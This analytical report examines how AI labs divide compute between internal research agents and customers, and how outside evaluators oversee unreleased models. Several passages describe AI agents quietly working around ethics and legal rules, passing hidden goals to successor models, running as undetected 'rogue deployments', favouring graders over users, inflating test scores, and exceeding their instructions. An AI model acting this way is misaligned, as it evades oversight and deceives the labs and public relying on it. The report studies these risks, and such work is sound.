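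Another premise is that labs restrict their internal models less. They usually disable some abilities before selling a model, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a lab has a reason to leave them out. A research agent also needs access to the lab's chips, code and training data, which no customer's chatbot gets, and it may be able to change the code that trains its successor. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what labs allowed their agents to do, but they predicted that AI would soon write most of the code for training future models. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest they were right.

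The most contested premise is that some research agents will have goals their developers didn't intend. This could happen because training rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, or because a model that behaves well in training behaves differently in new situations. Stix and colleagues imagine an agent with the broad mission to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so the lab gives it more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. It gets results sooner whenever it quietly works around a rule, and because the lab rewards results, it learns to work around rules more often. When they wrote this, the evidence consisted of controlled tests in which models had pursued hidden goals, but incompetently.

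A research agent that writes the next model's training code, selects its data and helps with the safety research could pass on its own goals or weaken the work that would expose them. The next model would then help build the one after that, with less human work each time. But people would have to miss the problem every time, and the agent would have to give its successor a particular set of goals, which the lab's own researchers can't yet do reliably.

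If an agent with no hidden goals makes a mistake in the code that grades a model's answers, the next model may still learn bad habits as a result.

All of this becomes more dangerous if research speeds up, because people have less time to check each model before the next one replaces it. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. They suppose that AI raises this to a factor of nine, so that a year's progress takes six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, since 9 = 3². Tripling the rate would give a factor of 3³ = 27, and a year's progress would take four months. Their example is therefore close to METR's central estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured the models' capabilities, not the efficiency of algorithms.

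### Power that outsiders can't see

Stix and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't require misaligned AI. An executive and a few trusted researchers might have sole use of a lab's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but AI workers could take their place. Outsiders might not notice, because progress that comes from better software doesn't require new data centres.

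METR's chart of Anthropic's progress, discussed in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows how outsiders can miss an acceleration. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear when the internal models are included. The public learned about it because Anthropic let METR see its data.

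Turning faster research into political power is a much bigger step. The scenario requires AI that beats the top human experts at tasks such as political persuasion, military command and hacking. It also requires a small group to use that AI without their colleagues finding out, which is harder at a lab where most employees use the same model. Restricting a dangerous model to a few people reduces careless use but leaves fewer people who could notice an abuse.

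### Why testing before release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, contrasts AI models with products such as cars. Carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car because the main danger is to the people who will use it. METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier.

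Theft of a model's parameters is particularly hard to undo. A lab can end most misuse of a model by switching it off, but someone can still steal the parameters as long as the lab stores them.

METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can stop outsiders from using a model for crimes such as hacking. But it also wants labs to test for dangerous abilities before many employees start using a model, forecast those abilities before training, and protect whistleblowers better. Existing laws may already cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release.

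METR's argument became stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

### What outside reviewers found

The broadest evidence on internal agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But 80,000 Hours'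 *Landmark new METR report* says the models were too clumsy at key steps to do meaningful damage yet. The premises about access and motives therefore looked plausible by early 2026. Lack of skill was an important reason the danger was low, but it is a weak safeguard because models have improved a lot since then.

Labs also write their own reports on these risks, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. METR (2026) thought Anthropic mostly represented the evidence clearly in its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR also reviewed the argument about catastrophic risk from automated research in Anthropic's February report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published an updated review covering the changes.

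Anthropic published another risk report in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found an overall speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

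The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Customers could hardly have judged this for themselves, because a product doesn't show how quickly its maker is developing the next one.

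### Do employees replace customers?

Internal use still produces feedback. Researchers at a lab give agents long, difficult tasks, can inspect the results closely, and often know the people who can fix the model. At OpenAI, people often had to step in during their agents' longer tasks. Some may only have answered an agent's question, but employees were evidently following the work and correcting it.

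Labs also later sell most of these models, or closely related ones. A lab that expects customers to object to a fault has a reason to fix it while the model is still internal.

A lab has far fewer employees than customers, but its employees may be enough to find most faults that matter inside the lab. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 researchers each give agents 50 tasks a day. The fault appears every two days, and if researchers notice half of the cases, someone will spot it about every four days. Ten million customers with one task a day each would run into it 100 times a day and, if they noticed one case in twenty, would spot it five times a day. Either group would probably find it within a couple of weeks. Researchers might never discover a fault that appears only in questions about Portuguese tax forms, for example, but that fault would do little harm inside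 the lab. The worrying faults are those in research work that researchers don't notice or don't mind.

This group includes faults that improve research scores. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often favoured what the grader wanted over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the result doesn't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary research.

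If an agent raises a model's test score without improving the model, the researcher sees an apparently good result and has little reason to question it. Customers will complain if the model performs worse than its scores suggested. Their complaints help the lab find flaws in its research as well as its products, and a lab that stops selling its best models loses that check.

Employees also have less leverage than customers. A bank unhappy with Claude can switch to GPT-6.2, but an Anthropic researcher can hardly move the lab's secret work to OpenAI's agents. Researchers share their employer's goal of faster progress, so they may tolerate an agent that breaks rules if it saves them a week.

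Even attentive employees may notice a problem too late. Stix and colleagues expect labs to discover many safety problems only after something has gone wrong in internal use. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that drafts emails, but the first failure of an agent that can change training code or start large computing jobs could be serious.

People who are neither employees nor customers can also object. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the public, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that after the details came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let in independent evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late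 August. But this pressure begins only once the public learns about a problem, which is less likely when the damage stays inside the lab.

### Why the share of compute may be the wrong measure

None of these dangers depends much on how many chips the research agents use. A thief needs one stored copy of a model, which uses no computing power until someone runs it. An executive who wanted to misuse a model might need only a small part of the lab's capacity, and one bad change to the training code could affect every copy of the next model.

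Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 illustrates the mismatch:

| Use | Share of compute | What a mistake could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 35% | Usually the result of one test |
| Synthetic data | 22% | What the next model learns, if the lab doesn't filter the mistake out |
| Customers | 13% | People and companies outside the lab |
| Research agents | 6% | The code, tests and plans for the next model |

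Synthetic data uses almost four times as much compute as research agents (22% versus 6%), but a model that only writes training text can't change the lab's code or start a job, and the lab can discard the text before training on it. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model might still try to corrupt its successor. A lab can generate an enormous amount of text fairly safely if people or an independent grader decide which text to keep. The risk is greater if the research agents decide, because they then also control how the synthetic data is used.

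The share of the agents' work that people check also matters. Suppose the agents at one lab use 6% of its compute and make 1,000 changes a day to its training code. People review 100 of those changes, and the other 900 go in unchecked. A second lab gives its agents 12% of its compute and gets 2,000 changes a day, but people review them all. The second lab gives its agents twice the share of its compute but is better protected against bad changes.

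If a lab doubles its agents' compute without hiring more reviewers, people will check a smaller fraction of the agents' work. Stix and colleagues expect agents eventually to write code faster than people can review it. A rise in the agents' share of compute is therefore a reason to ask who is checking their work, although we can't learn that from the share alone.

The customers' share of computing power has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show which models customers use. A lab could give customers 60% of its chips but run only last year's model on them, while its own agents used a much stronger one. Customers would give the lab plenty of feedback about the old model, but they couldn't tell it what was wrong with the new one because they had never used it. They could still put pressure on the company as a whole, since it would depend on them for money.

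### Evaluators inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can examine models that customers never see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some information relevant to its safety work because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

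Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

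These categories are narrower than the terms for METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Those terms let Anthropic remove any information that wasn't already public, which is why much of the evidence is missing from that report. The public may therefore learn more from future reports, but details of how Anthropic builds its models will probably stay secret.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The table summarises the terms at both labs:

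| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | The alignment work covers only one training run at first |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal use | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
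| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the evaluators "embedded assessors". Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that evaluators need to talk to employees, who can tell them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist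 yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's voluntary decision to let them in. But he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI pays for the compute and approves which Transluce staff may take part.

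In some ways these evaluators can do more than customers. They can study an unreleased model, read records of its training and find out how a lab responded to a failure. But there are only a few of them, and if they find a problem, they can't take business elsewhere. They can publish their findings, within the limits they have agreed to, and hope that the lab, its investors or a government will respond.

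The limit on Transluce matters most for models that customers never see. During its six weeks at OpenAI, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't learn what it finds about that model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. The public will have to rely more on Apollo Research, which plans to publish a report that covers internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from that report, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

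## Signs that would confirm or refute the projection

Most public evidence on how labs divide their chips will still come from accounts, prices, usage limits and release dates, although outside evaluators can now see more of what happens inside Anthropic and OpenAI. During 2027 this evidence should begin to show which of two views is closer to the truth. In AI 2027, labs shift compute towards research as their agents improve. In the customer-led forecasts, customers keep or gain a large share. These forecasts include Epoch AI's projection of rough parity, Erdil and Barnett's argument about ordinary work, and OpenAI's plan for investors.

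The figures in the second column come from Dean or follow from Dean's numbers. The customer-led forecasts contain few figures for individual years, so the third column mostly shows the direction of change.

| Sign | Internal shift, 2027 | Customer-led, 2027 | Latest reading | Possible false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share in audited accounts | About 79% for the year | Around half, or falling towards it | OpenAI 46% (2025, estimated); Anthropic about 67% or more (early 2026, unaudited) | Weak sales leave spare chips for research |
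| Agent compute per researcher, against customer volume | Agents' compute grows five- to sixfold, customers' less than twofold | Customers' compute grows at least as fast | OpenAI's median researcher up about 40-fold from March to August; customer total unknown | A tiny starting point; changes in token prices |
| Release delays | Six months or more, until rivals catch up | Weeks or a few months, until safeguards or fixes are ready | Mythos about four months, over misuse; GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled after failed tests | A lab cites safety to protect a research lead |
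| Customers rationed while research grows | Limits continue after new chips arrive | Limits end when new chips arrive | Anthropic cut quotas, then rented extra chips | The lab underestimated demand |
| Revenue per chip serving customers | Nearly doubles, to $78,000 per H100e | Falls with competition or rises in a shortage | Anthropic at least $5.50 per dollar of customer compute, then price cuts | Models become cheaper to run |
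| Compute spending against revenue | Compute grows 2.5 times, revenue 3.1 times | Similar growth rates | Anthropic's third quarter: compute up 77%, revenue up 47% | Chips ordered a year or more earlier |
| Measured research speed-up | 4 times in early 2027, 50 times by the third quarter | Modest, then levelling off | About 2 times at Anthropic; none significant at Google DeepMind | More research compute; choice of benchmarks |
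| AI-written code | Nearly all | Nearly all | Over 90% at Anthropic | Agents write longer code |

### Which signs separate the two views

A sign is informative only if it is much more likely under one view than under the other. AI-written code is not informative in this sense, because better coding agents are worth more to both customers and labs. Benchmarks of research skill have the same problem. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. That improvement makes them more useful to both labs and customers.

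Even the share of research that Claude leads is a weak sign of whether the projection is right. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may nearly fully automate it by the end of that year. Even if that happened, Anthropic would still have to decide how many chips to give its customers.

The most informative sign is a lab giving research a growing share of its computing power while customers want to buy more than it will sell them. If the customer-led view is right, the lab should give customers more chips, because they would pay well for them. A lab that gives the chips to research instead must value the research more than the sales it turns down.

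Anthropic's figures for early 2026 partly fit this pattern, since the share of its compute used for research rose while revenue grew very quickly and some customers ran into usage limits. But its models also became much cheaper to serve, and the compute it used for customers still grew. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept such limits for months after a large delivery of chips, because limits during a shortage may only mean that it ordered too few.

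The reason a release delay ends is better evidence of a lab's motive than the delay's length. If Anthropic announces better filters against misuse and ends its pause on releasing new frontier models within weeks, its stated reason for the pause was probably the real one. If it keeps the models internal for several more months and then releases them just after a rival launches something similar, it more likely held them back for a research advantage.

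A shortage can raise prices, and therefore revenue per chip, whether or not the lab is moving chips to research, so revenue per chip needs to be read alongside customers' share of compute. If both rise, customers are winning the competition with research for chips.

A lab that shifts computing power to its own research won't necessarily buy compute faster than its revenue grows. Dean forecasts that revenue will grow faster in 2027, because the lab pays for its research by earning far more from each chip that serves customers. Growth is also uneven, so it is hard to learn much from one quarter in which compute grew faster. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's compute costs rose by 64% in the second quarter of 2026 while revenue rose by 144%, but that compute costs grew faster than revenue in the third. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the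 combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

### What a faster research programme would show

Dean expects AI to make research progress 4 times as fast in the first quarter of 2027, 10 times in the second and 50 times in the third. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about 2 times. The forecast rises so steeply that even a rough measurement in mid-2027 should show whether progress is matching AI 2027's timetable.

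METR's estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

People also use "speed-up" for different quantities, which Cotra shows can differ widely. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if AI affects only the algorithms, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates,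 so Cotra estimates that labour has to become about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a fourfold gain should mean that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but each did four hours of work in every hour. Comparing the staff's 12 with Dean's forecast of 4 would wrongly suggest that AI 2027 had been far too cautious.

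Tests outside the labs give lower figures. In February, METR (2026) reported on a new experiment with programmers, some of whom had taken part in its early-2025 study, which found that AI slowed them down. The returning programmers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were an estimated 4% faster. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks that had dropped out of the experiment. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value.

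A real speed-up can also have a cause other than better agents. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

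Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting that extra compute lowers the estimate of AI's direct contribution to Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

If the internal-shift view is right, the share of a lab's computing power used for research should rise soon after agents make that research much faster. If agents made a lab's research four times as fast but this share stayed flat for a year, that would count heavily against the view, because it would mean that customers had become more valuable at least as quickly as research had.

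### How far one observation should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives the internal-shift view a 30% chance and the customer-led view 70%, after accounting for the 2026 figures. A leading lab then reports that its research share rose by at least five percentage points in 2027, a year when it also turned customers away. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance under the internal-shift view and a 15% chance under the customer-led view.

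To update, the reader multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or 63%. A reader who doubted the shift should now think it somewhat more likely than not. The table shows the same calculation for other observations. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance under internal shift | Chance under customer-led view | Belief in the shift moves from 30% to |
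|---|---|---|---|
| Research share rises while the lab turns customers away | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| The same, but a bad demand forecast could easily explain it | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| The lab publishes its figures and this did not happen | 40% | 85% | 17% |
| AI writes 95% of the lab's code | 95% | 90% | 31% |

Because the signal could be false, the observation counts for about half as much as it otherwise would. Before drawing a conclusion from the lab's research share, it is therefore worth checking whether the lab had simply ordered too few chips.

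Several signs can also have the same cause. A lab that turns customers away can usually charge the rest more, whatever its reason for limiting them, so a doubling of its revenue per chip would add less evidence once the reader knows about the limits. Considered alone, the doubling might be three times as likely under the internal-shift view, which would raise the reader's estimate from 63% to 84%. Given the limits, it might be only 1.4 times as likely, which would raise the estimate to 71%.

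The probability that agents will use more compute than customers should rise much less, because most of the compute that shifts towards research could go to experiments, as it does in Dean's forecast. If the reader thinks agents would use more than customers in one out of five cases where compute shifts towards research, and never otherwise, the probability rises only from 6% to 13%.

### Published ways to measure research automation

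The fullest proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which describes fourteen metrics, including staff surveys, the time researchers spend on different tasks, the number of researchers, and attempts by AI systems to sabotage research.

Only one of the fourteen, the distribution of compute, directly measures the split between research and customers. A lab would report how many operations it uses for evaluation, experiments, internal inference, external deployment and several stages of training. Chan and colleagues suggest classifying jobs automatically when researchers submit them to a cluster. They expect this to be fairly easy, because labs already track their compute closely to control costs.

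The metric would measure research share well, but agent share is harder to measure because Chan and colleagues don't list synthetic data as a separate use of computing power. A lab that counted synthetic data generation as internal inference would seem to run far more research agents than it does. At the invented lab described earlier, internal inference would come to 36 units instead of 6, and agent share would appear to be 60% instead of 20%. To test the strongest claim, the metric needs a separate category for synthetic data.

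Chan and colleagues also propose measuring capital share, the share of AI research spending that goes to compute. At OpenAI it was about 50% in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates that the company spent $7.5 billion on research compute and $15 billion on all research and development. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also mean larger training runs or more expensive chips. Because the measure excludes compute used to serve customers, it can't show whether research is taking compute from them.

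Both metrics measure changes that have already happened, and neither closely tracks the pace of research. If people still do one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, that task may limit progress even after AI has taken over the rest. Automating it could then greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics.

Other published measures cover different parts of the split:

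- Dean and Larsen's log of chip-hours, like Chan and colleagues' metric, would have to list synthetic data separately to give the agent share.
- Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work used 12% of its research compute comes closest to measuring agents, but the company would have to say whether this includes the experiments they start.
- Epoch AI's tracker covers the total capacity of five labs but does not identify agents.
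- METR's speed-up estimate contains no compute split, though its staff inside the labs may be able to check one.

Chan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Forethought, another research group, on whether better software alone could make AI progress keep accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree too widely for theory to settle the question. The trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would show how useful extra agents are, so they could provide an earlier sign than any of these records.

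Getting labs to publish the figures is a bigger obstacle than defining them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive because the data reveal a lab's resources to competitors. They suggest that governments collect the data confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the industry. OpenAI shifted computing power towards customers in 2025 and Anthropic shifted it towards research in early 2026, and industry totals could hide such opposite changes.

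New American laws may do little to show how labs divide their chips between research and customers. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want companies to disclose their progress in automating research, but oppose requiring this by law. They would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. Among the bills they describe, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would make developers send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty would reveal the division of chips.

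Even good data need agreed thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues set no clear threshold for excessive automation, and that Anthropic has not said which values of its own metrics would trigger limits.

### What would refute each claim

The thresholds below are this report's own and test the three claims distinguished at the start. They apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Inference on partners' clouds counts as customer use. A claim fails if at least two of the three labs fall below the lower threshold, and holds if at least two exceed the upper one. Any other result, including a lack of figures by 30 June 2028, leaves the claim undecided.

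| Claim | Measure and period | Refuted below | Confirmed above | Dean's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research takes most compute | Research share, all of 2027 | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| Most inference is internal | Internal inference share, last quarter of 2027 | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Agents use more than customers | Agent share, last quarter of 2027 | 40% | 60% | 32% |

The gaps between the thresholds allow for measurement error. They are wider for the two inference measures because labs may differ in what they count as training, data generation and agent use.

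If Dean's forecast comes true, it will refute the strongest claim, the one about agents, for 2027. Supporters could still argue that agents will overtake customers later, so the claim needs a test that doesn't depend on AI 2027's timetable. The claim fails if AI does at least 90% of a leading lab's research with full autonomy and the lab's agent share is still below 40% a year later. It also fails if no leading lab has reached an agent share of 50% by 31 December 2030.

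Labs may never publish their agent share, but it is possible to test the strongest claim without it. Agents overtake customers only when their share of research compute exceeds

customers' share of all compute ÷ research's share of all compute

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used 33% of its computing power for customers and 67% for research, so its research agents would have needed about 49% of research compute to overtake customers. Anthropic estimated the agents' share at 12% for July. Dean forecasts that customers' share will fall to 13% at the end of 2027. Agents would then need only 16% of research compute to overtake customers, but Dean expects them to have 7%.
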